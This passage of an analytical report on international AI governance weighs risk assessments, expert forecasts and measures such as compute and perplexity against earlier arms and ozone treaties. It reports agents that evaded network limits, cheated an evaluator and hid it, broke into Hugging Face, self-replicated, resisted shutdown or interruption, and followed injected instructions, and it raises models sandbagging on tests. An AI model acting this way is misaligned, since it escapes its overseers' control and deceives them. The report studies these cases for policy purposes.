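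Visible damage matters less than its prominence in public debate suggests. Dying lakes and strontium-90 in children's teeth probably helped, but governments also agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons when larger tests were causing no additional suffering. Only one of the four successful agreements had complete verification. Governments accepted an ozone treaty that relied on countries reporting their own production, and an atmospheric test ban even though tests in deep space could not be detected. They demanded stricter verification when they thought cheating would bring a military advantage.

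Of the cases in the table, recombinant DNA has the weakest science but one of the clearest records of restraint. Biologists held back without a model because waiting a few months did them little harm and few laboratories were involved. But having few parties does not help much when each would give up a lot by holding back. Two superpowers dominated the talks on underground tests, for example, and both still wanted to develop new weapons.

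The threshold game shows why cost matters so much. In the example above, where the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, restraint collapses when each unit costs 1. If a substitute lowers the cost to 0.20, the widest tolerable range becomes 15 ÷ (0.20 − 0.05) = 100, so full restraint is just sustainable even if the science doesn't improve. The game is less useful for explaining why having fewer actors helps. Adding states makes each one's share smaller, which reduces what it saves by dropping out. The advantage of small numbers probably comes from things the game leaves out, such as how easily a few parties can bargain and notice when one of them cheats.

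Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, and five of the cases concern nuclear weapons and mostly the same governments. Anyone who scores the cases also knows how they ended, and may judge that a substitute was affordable because somebody eventually bought it. The conditions also affect one another. DuPont was already looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s, when the chemistry was still in dispute, so scientists had started to lower the cost of a treaty years before governments began negotiating one.

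## Do governments share a scientific picture of the risks of advanced AI?

Scientists from China, the United States and dozens of other countries have signed similar descriptions of the risks of advanced AI. They agree that AI systems are improving quickly, that criminals already use them, and that nobody can guarantee control over more capable ones. But they have no agreed way to calculate how likely a catastrophe is, and forecasters who debated the question for eight weeks still gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Governments share at most a scientific assessment of AI, rather than a scientific model, and the United States government has distanced itself from both main assessments.

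### Two assessments and who writes them

The older of the two began at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and he and the writers decide its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback but does not approve the report. China nominated a member. The United States nominated one for the first edition but not the second, although the writers include researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT.

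The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In February 2026 it confirmed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour. The United States voted against, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", according to Euronews (2026). Two of the members are American, two are Chinese and one is Russian, but all serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

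The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July. The panel calls the text a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. UN officials do not review or approve the findings. The panel covers only civilian uses of AI, so it leaves out the uses that rival armed forces would find hardest to give up.

AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the panel with the IPCC, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries, whereas no government has approved either AI assessment. Approval makes it harder for governments to claim later, in negotiations, that they never accepted the findings. Without it, the writers can work faster and more freely, avoiding the tight government control that Haas criticized in climate science, but ministers can also ignore findings they dislike.

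### What they found

The two assessments largely agree on misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that in one competition an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The UN panel adds that agents are easy targets. Attackers hid instructions in material read by widely used AI coding agents, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

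The assessments differ more on loss of control. In February, Bengio's team wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, although the systems were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel stressed that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that laboratory systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

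The difference comes partly from the definitions. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel later defined it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that ignores its limits for a week until engineers switch it off might meet the second definition but not the first. Two governments that accepted different reports could therefore disagree about whether loss of control had already occurred.

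Where the two assessments agree, they do not independently confirm each other. Bengio leads both, and two UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the other report. Both groups also read much of the same research.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the UN summary of the brief, no human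 directed the agents' individual steps.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. The known damage was small. Scientific American reports that the agents accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel gave two readings of the episode. One is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers more serious, is that the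 way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done.

The panel concluded only that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents, and that uncertainty about the danger is not evidence of safety. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

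Others draw more definite conclusions. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, lists a global catastrophe from loss of control within the next one to ten years as a possible outcome. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. But he counts three major incidents of agents escaping their test environments, so the breach was not just one company's bad luck. The expert Scientific American interviewed thought better planning could have limited the breach, but also that people would come to see it as a turning point.

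The Antarctic ozone hole is the closest parallel among the earlier cases. It was also an observed event that made a theoretical danger more believable, and scientists also disagreed at first about its cause. But within about two years they had flown instruments into the hole and found the chlorine their theory required. Researchers investigating the OpenAI agents can read logs and repeat the tests, but they have no theory precise enough to predict what they should find.

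### A trend that can be measured

Some facts about AI are as measurable as the size of a seismic wave. METR, an American non-profit organisation, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and works out how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails half of its attempts. The UN panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. In symbols,

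L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

where L₀ is the length today, t the time that passes and d the doubling time. If agents can now do a one-hour task, then in two years they will do tasks of about 11 hours if d is seven months, and 64 hours if it is four. So even a trend that everyone accepts leaves a sixfold range after two years.

The figure also depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's estimates for a 50% success rate are several times longer, though METR warns that those above 16 hours are highly uncertain.

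Other measures have different weaknesses. The best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, but such tests can't measure further progress once models answer nearly every question correctly. The OECD's count of media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, but some of that rise may only reflect journalists' growing interest.

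None of these measures indicates how likely a catastrophe is. Seismologists could calibrate their yield formula on real explosions. AI researchers would need a similar formula to convert task length into a level of danger, but they have nothing to calibrate it on. Modellers of nuclear winter had no past case either, but they could calculate how much sunlight a given amount of smoke would block.

Bengio's three conditions suggest what an equation might look like:

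P = g × c × e

One way to estimate the risk from an AI system is to multiply the probability that it acquires a harmful goal, the probability that it is then capable enough to pursue that goal, and the probability that its surroundings let it succeed. Someone who puts each at 10 per cent gets an overall risk of 0.1 per cent. Someone who puts each at 50 per cent gets 12.5 per cent, which is 125 times higher. The ozone modellers also multiplied uncertain numbers, but chemists could measure most of those numbers in a laboratory and correct them. For AI, only the capability estimate has anything like a measured trend to support it.

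Ajeya Cotra, an American researcher on AI risk, similarly calls the science of loss of control nascent at best in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to pass the tests.

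Nobody has identified a threshold of AI capability beyond which control fails. In Barrett's game, uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation break down, though cooperation can survive a wide range of uncertainty when the possible loss is very large.

### How far apart are the experts?

Several groups have asked experts to estimate the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts, a research project in California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their differences for eight weeks.

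| Study | Group | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power for humanity | 5% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Discussion, 2023 | Worried group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
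| Discussion, 2023 | Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The outcomes differ slightly between rows, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The medians also don show how widely opinions vary within each group. In the survey, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

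In the 2023 exercise, discussion barely changed either group's views, although each had read the other's arguments and could often restate them. They disagreed more about how fast AI could disrupt the world than about what it would do in the next few years. Both groups thought some kind of very bad outcome from AI was fairly likely over the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at about 40 per cent and the sceptics at about 30 per cent.

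Checking forecasts against events has not settled the matter either. When the institute reviewed the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Several systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. All these exercises took place before the breach of Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

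The disagreement matters less for cheap precautions. By the rule that justified giving up mirror bacteria, the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, and the worried group, who put it at 20 per cent, should both support any precaution that would remove the risk altogether and costs less than about a thousandth of the possible damage. They could disagree about more expensive ones. Stopping the development of more capable AI would mean giving up large and uncertain benefits, so whether they supported it would depend heavily on their estimates of the risk.

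### Can rivals reproduce the findings?

Chinese researchers have run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, including on American models. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on Meta's Llama had made working copies of themselves in 50 per cent of trials, and agents built on Alibaba's Qwen in 90 per cent. The team concluded that AI had crossed a "red line". Britain's AI Security Institute also tested self-replication, but split it into steps, such as renting computers, obtaining money and persisting on a new machine. It found in April 2025 that leading models managed many of the steps but were not yet a credible threat.

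The two results are compatible. The Fudan agents copied files already on the machine, while the British test measured whether a model could spread across the internet against some resistance. But the teams had not agreed beforehand on what counts as replication. American and Soviet seismologists also failed to agree on definitions beforehand in 1959.

The two countries' researchers came closer to agreement on biological weapons. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models against two levels, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. It found no model past the red line, but it could not rule out that most were past the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Western companies had similarly reported that they could not rule out harm. These findings are only partly independent, because the Shanghai team used some tests that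 Western researchers had written.

Countries can check a rival's AI models more easily when anyone can download them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models this way, so an American government centre could test them on its own computers in September 2025. It found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep their best models private, so Chinese scientists cannot test them in the same way.

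The fullest recent Chinese-led account of these risks is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The report concludes that fraud, false information and failures in critical systems are already doing harm, while the triggers and likelihood of a catastrophe remain uncertain. It sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. It also finds that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance in important fields.

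This is very close to the UN panel's position. But the World Internet Conference relied heavily on Western evidence, including METR's task-length measurements, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of incidents in which their models had affected real systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the three leaders of the Conference's work, had informally reviewed Bengio's report, and another contributor, Malcolm Murray, had led one of its chapters. Soviet work on nuclear winter similarly borrowed from American research.

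The report does cite some Chinese evidence. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tested models on long tasks and in simulated operating systems, and some exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a human interrupted them. Two groups have seen similar behaviour under different conditions, which is useful but harder to interpret than a proper model comparison. Such a comparison could have been possible if the institute had used the same scenarios as an American laboratory.

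Leading scientists from both countries also issue joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that replicates itself without permission, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group warned in London in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology.

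These scientists look much like one of Haas's epistemic communities, but they chose one another, so their unanimity does not show what the whole field thinks. Official Chinese media also carry such warnings, which is slightly better evidence of what governments think. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A government that thought the claim was a Western trick to slow China down would be less likely to publicise it.

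### Balance, secrecy and speed

Critics doubt that the assessments are neutral. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties could bias the panel in either direction, because some early investors in Anthropic also fund research on catastrophic risk. Bengio is a prominent campaigner for caution, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, also worked on his report. Their involvement offers some protection against a one-sided text, though Bengio, as chair, makes the final decisions about it.

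Dependence on the companies is harder to answer. The UN panel acknowledges that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Outside reviewers may see little more. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic neither blocked publication nor removed anything, and METR expects better terms in future. For the breach of Hugging Face, the UN panel could at least compare two companies' accounts with an independent investigation by METR, whose president also testified about the incident to a United States Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). For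 AI, however, rival governments have nothing like the seismometers and air samples that let scientists check Soviet explosions and Chinese factories from a distance.

The reports also lag behind events. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so their report was already more than half a year out of date at the time of the breach. The AI groups know they cannot take the five to seven years that the IPCC spends on a full assessment. The UN panel issued its brief on the breach two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. But if task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, they will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the two annual reports.

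Both groups describe this as an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for proof may get it too late to use. The ozone negotiators faced a mild form of this problem when they signed before scientists could explain the ozone hole, but the damage built up over decades, so they had time to correct the limits later. The UN panel warns that mistakes with AI are not always reversible, and nobody can yet show which ones could be reversed.

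## Could states agree on a measure of AI and check compliance?

States could limit advanced AI without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The superpowers capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without any model of the harm that larger tests would do. States would still need a common measure for the limit and a way to check compliance. Researchers and companies have proposed three measures: the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, and how well it does on tests of ability. Developers can already calculate all three. But each measure misses part of what makes a model capable or dangerous, and foreign governments cannot independently check the figures for a model that its developer keeps private.

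A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. It can measure how well the model predicts only once the first stage of training is under way, and can get test scores only once it has a working model. Early measurements are more useful for enforcing a limit, because a finished model is a file that people can copy. However, early measurements are a poorer guide to what the finished system will be able to do.

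### Counting operations

Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each parameter, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

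6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would regulate models above some amount of training compute. The thresholds range from 10²¹ operations, proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. European Union law also uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. The model in the example used 12,000 times the compute of the lowest threshold, slightly more than the European one and far less than the American one. Its developer could get under the European threshold by training it on 16 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10²⁴ operations) instead of 20 trillion, and the model would probably lose little ability.

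The proposals can differ ten-thousandfold because nobody has a formula for estimating danger from compute. Scholefield and colleagues would use compute only to decide which models need scrutiny. Above their threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and its developer, and could order a pause. A threshold that is too low would mainly lead to some unnecessary audits, but one that is too high would leave dangerous models unexamined.

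Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If researchers each year halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a model as able as the one in the example would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations next year, which is below the European threshold, and 1.5 × 10²⁴ in three years. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested doing so as often as every couple of months. The ozone treaty required a review only every four years.

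A threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high, because the American reporting rule would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, disclosed that December that most of them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. These included models more capable than any before them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

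Developers also use computation after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and software rewards its successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this computation. Users can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the model in the example performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ to write a million. The longer attempt may solve a problem the shorter one cannot, but neither adds to the training total.

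A kiloton did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974, so the superpowers never had to revise their limit to preserve its meaning. Scientists sometimes corrected ozone depletion potentials as they learned more about the chemicals, but the chemicals themselves had not changed. With AI, the link between compute and ability changes whenever someone finds a better way to train a model.

### How well a model predicts text

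A measure of results rather than effort would take better algorithms into account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

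Here n is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before processing it, p₂ is the same for the second token, and so on. Researchers call L the loss, or log-perplexity. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.8, the perplexity falls to about 6.0.

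OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.70 to 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. If treaty negotiators worked at their usual pace, companies could go beyond a proposed limit before any state signed the treaty.

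On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure and thought the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not give a number for that limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued that companies needed common rules because a cautious company can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after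 an agent escaped from its training environment, and said this had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

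Loss depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't reflect whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with each model's score on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
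| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and designed the index, but OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among several but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart.

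Kaplan also thought that companies could easily cheat by changing their training methods in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme case, a developer could add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary, give it a probability of one half at every step, and halve the probability of everything else. The loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, which is three times the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that did the mathematics. Software that discards the token would then restore the original model exactly. An inspector with access to the model would notice such a crude trick, but might not recognise an unusual choice of training data as cheating.

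His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit on loss could make AI less safe even if every company obeyed it.

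Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models. If the leading companies' private models behaved the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if the limit left companies with no other way to improve their models. Halving the speed would still give governments and safety researchers more time.

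*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. American seismologists had a similar problem when they applied a yield formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan, and they needed a joint experiment at the Soviet site to settle the correction. The AI problem should be easier to solve, since Ivanov ran all 19 models on the same recent texts and adjusted for their different tokens. Governments could do the same with private models if the developers allowed it. But a formula linking loss to ability would go out of date whenever developers changed their methods, a difficulty the seismologists did not face because the rock under the test site stayed the same.

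### Testing what a model can do

Kaplan would supplement loss with measures of a trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such tests can take account of reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as pretraining, and some measure the danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. If 10 per cent of those without help succeeded and 30 per cent of those with it did, the model would have tripled the success rate. A government could understand that result without knowing how the model worked.

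Most tests are cheaper and harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. A failure is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, and small changes to a question's wording can change the score considerably. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

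Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, honest scores cannot go much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, was much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

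A treaty that prohibited scores above 80 per cent would therefore have to specify the setup, since GPT-6.2 Astra would exceed the limit with one setup but not the other. The treaty would also need new tests every few months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

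Developers now want high scores because these attract customers, but a treaty that banned high-scoring models would give them a reason to train a model to do badly on the test and well elsewhere. Testers could make this harder by keeping their questions secret. Other governments would then have to trust questions they had not seen, much as delegates early in the ozone talks were asked to trust forecasts they could not check.

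### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Training compute has a practical advantage over the other two measures because it requires a lot of specialised hardware. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so governments could start by checking sales records. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

A good AI chip of 2023 could realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them could train the model in the example in about 35 days and, with their cooling, would use about 15 megawatts, as much as roughly 12,000 American homes. A hundred thousand chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Counting a country's chips can therefore establish the most training it could have done, but not how much it did, because most AI chips spend much of their time serving users.

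Small errors in the count also matter. If a country has 2 million such chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 20,000 are enough for two of these training runs at once. As algorithms improve, a cheat will have to hide fewer chips.

Inspectors at a data centre could learn more by comparing serial numbers with sales records, reading the electricity meters, and examining logs to see whether thousands of chips had worked on one job for weeks. An operator might try to hide such a job by dividing it among several sites or describing it as ordinary service to customers. It could also train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, stop, and later train it with another 9 × 10²⁴. Each run would be below the European threshold, but the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵, so a treaty would have to count all the computation that went into a model, not just the latest run.

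These methods resemble decoupling, in which a state sets off a nuclear test in a cavity to weaken the signal without giving up the test. But physicists could calculate how far a cavity would weaken the signal, and so how large a hidden test might be. Nobody can put a similar limit on how much capability a developer could get from a small, well-hidden set of chips. A state hiding nuclear tests would also have to repeat them, whereas an AI developer may need to succeed only once and can then copy the model to any number of places.

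AI is also harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear testing was. Seismic waves from nuclear tests in Kazakhstan reached Norway whether or not the Soviet government cooperated. Satellites can detect a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are calculating. Verification of AI would therefore depend heavily on inspectors inside the country, which the Soviet Union refused to accept in the early 1960s. Inspectors might also learn military and commercial secrets.

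### Assessors inside the companies

Some companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, though not under any treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In October 2026 the company announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and describes agreements with four assessors. OpenAI can also redact confidential information,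 and it can ask for delays.

An assessor of this kind could detect things that chip counts would miss. With access to the training code, an assessor could see a trick that inflated the loss, or find that a company had labelled a training run as customer service. But assessors see only the companies that admit them, so they would not learn about a secret government project or an uncooperative firm abroad.

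The first results show how much a company may still want to withhold. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list, in general terms, the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

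The terms were still better than those of METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked that review. Readers can also judge the conclusions more fairly because METR told them what kinds of evidence were missing, but they cannot repeat the analysis. METR and Anthropic researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

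Seismologists also dealt with secret data, but when the American government did not explain its correction for Soviet yields, critics could test it against public earthquake records. There is no comparable public record of work inside AI companies, apart from the models they release. Announcing the yield of a past test also did little to help a rival build a better bomb, whereas evidence of how AI speeds up research might help a rival speed up its own. Full disclosure could therefore increase the danger a treaty was meant to limit.

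Governments could reduce this problem by letting a few trusted assessors see everything and publish only whether a company had complied. That might satisfy the American public, but probably not the Chinese government, which has little reason to trust an American organisation's findings on American companies. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The equivalent for AI would be Chinese assessors at OpenAI and American ones at DeepSeek, and neither country has agreed to anything like it.

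### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies have a larger role in developing it, experts disagree more about its risks, and its future is harder to predict. Several of these differences make verification harder. Governments would also have more reason to resist or evade a limit on AI than a ban on large nuclear tests, because a limit on AI could disrupt hospitals and banks.

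Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it gives researchers concepts to work with, helps them spot policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but the review's method favours this conclusion. The review included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it probably left out researchers who thought the comparison useless.

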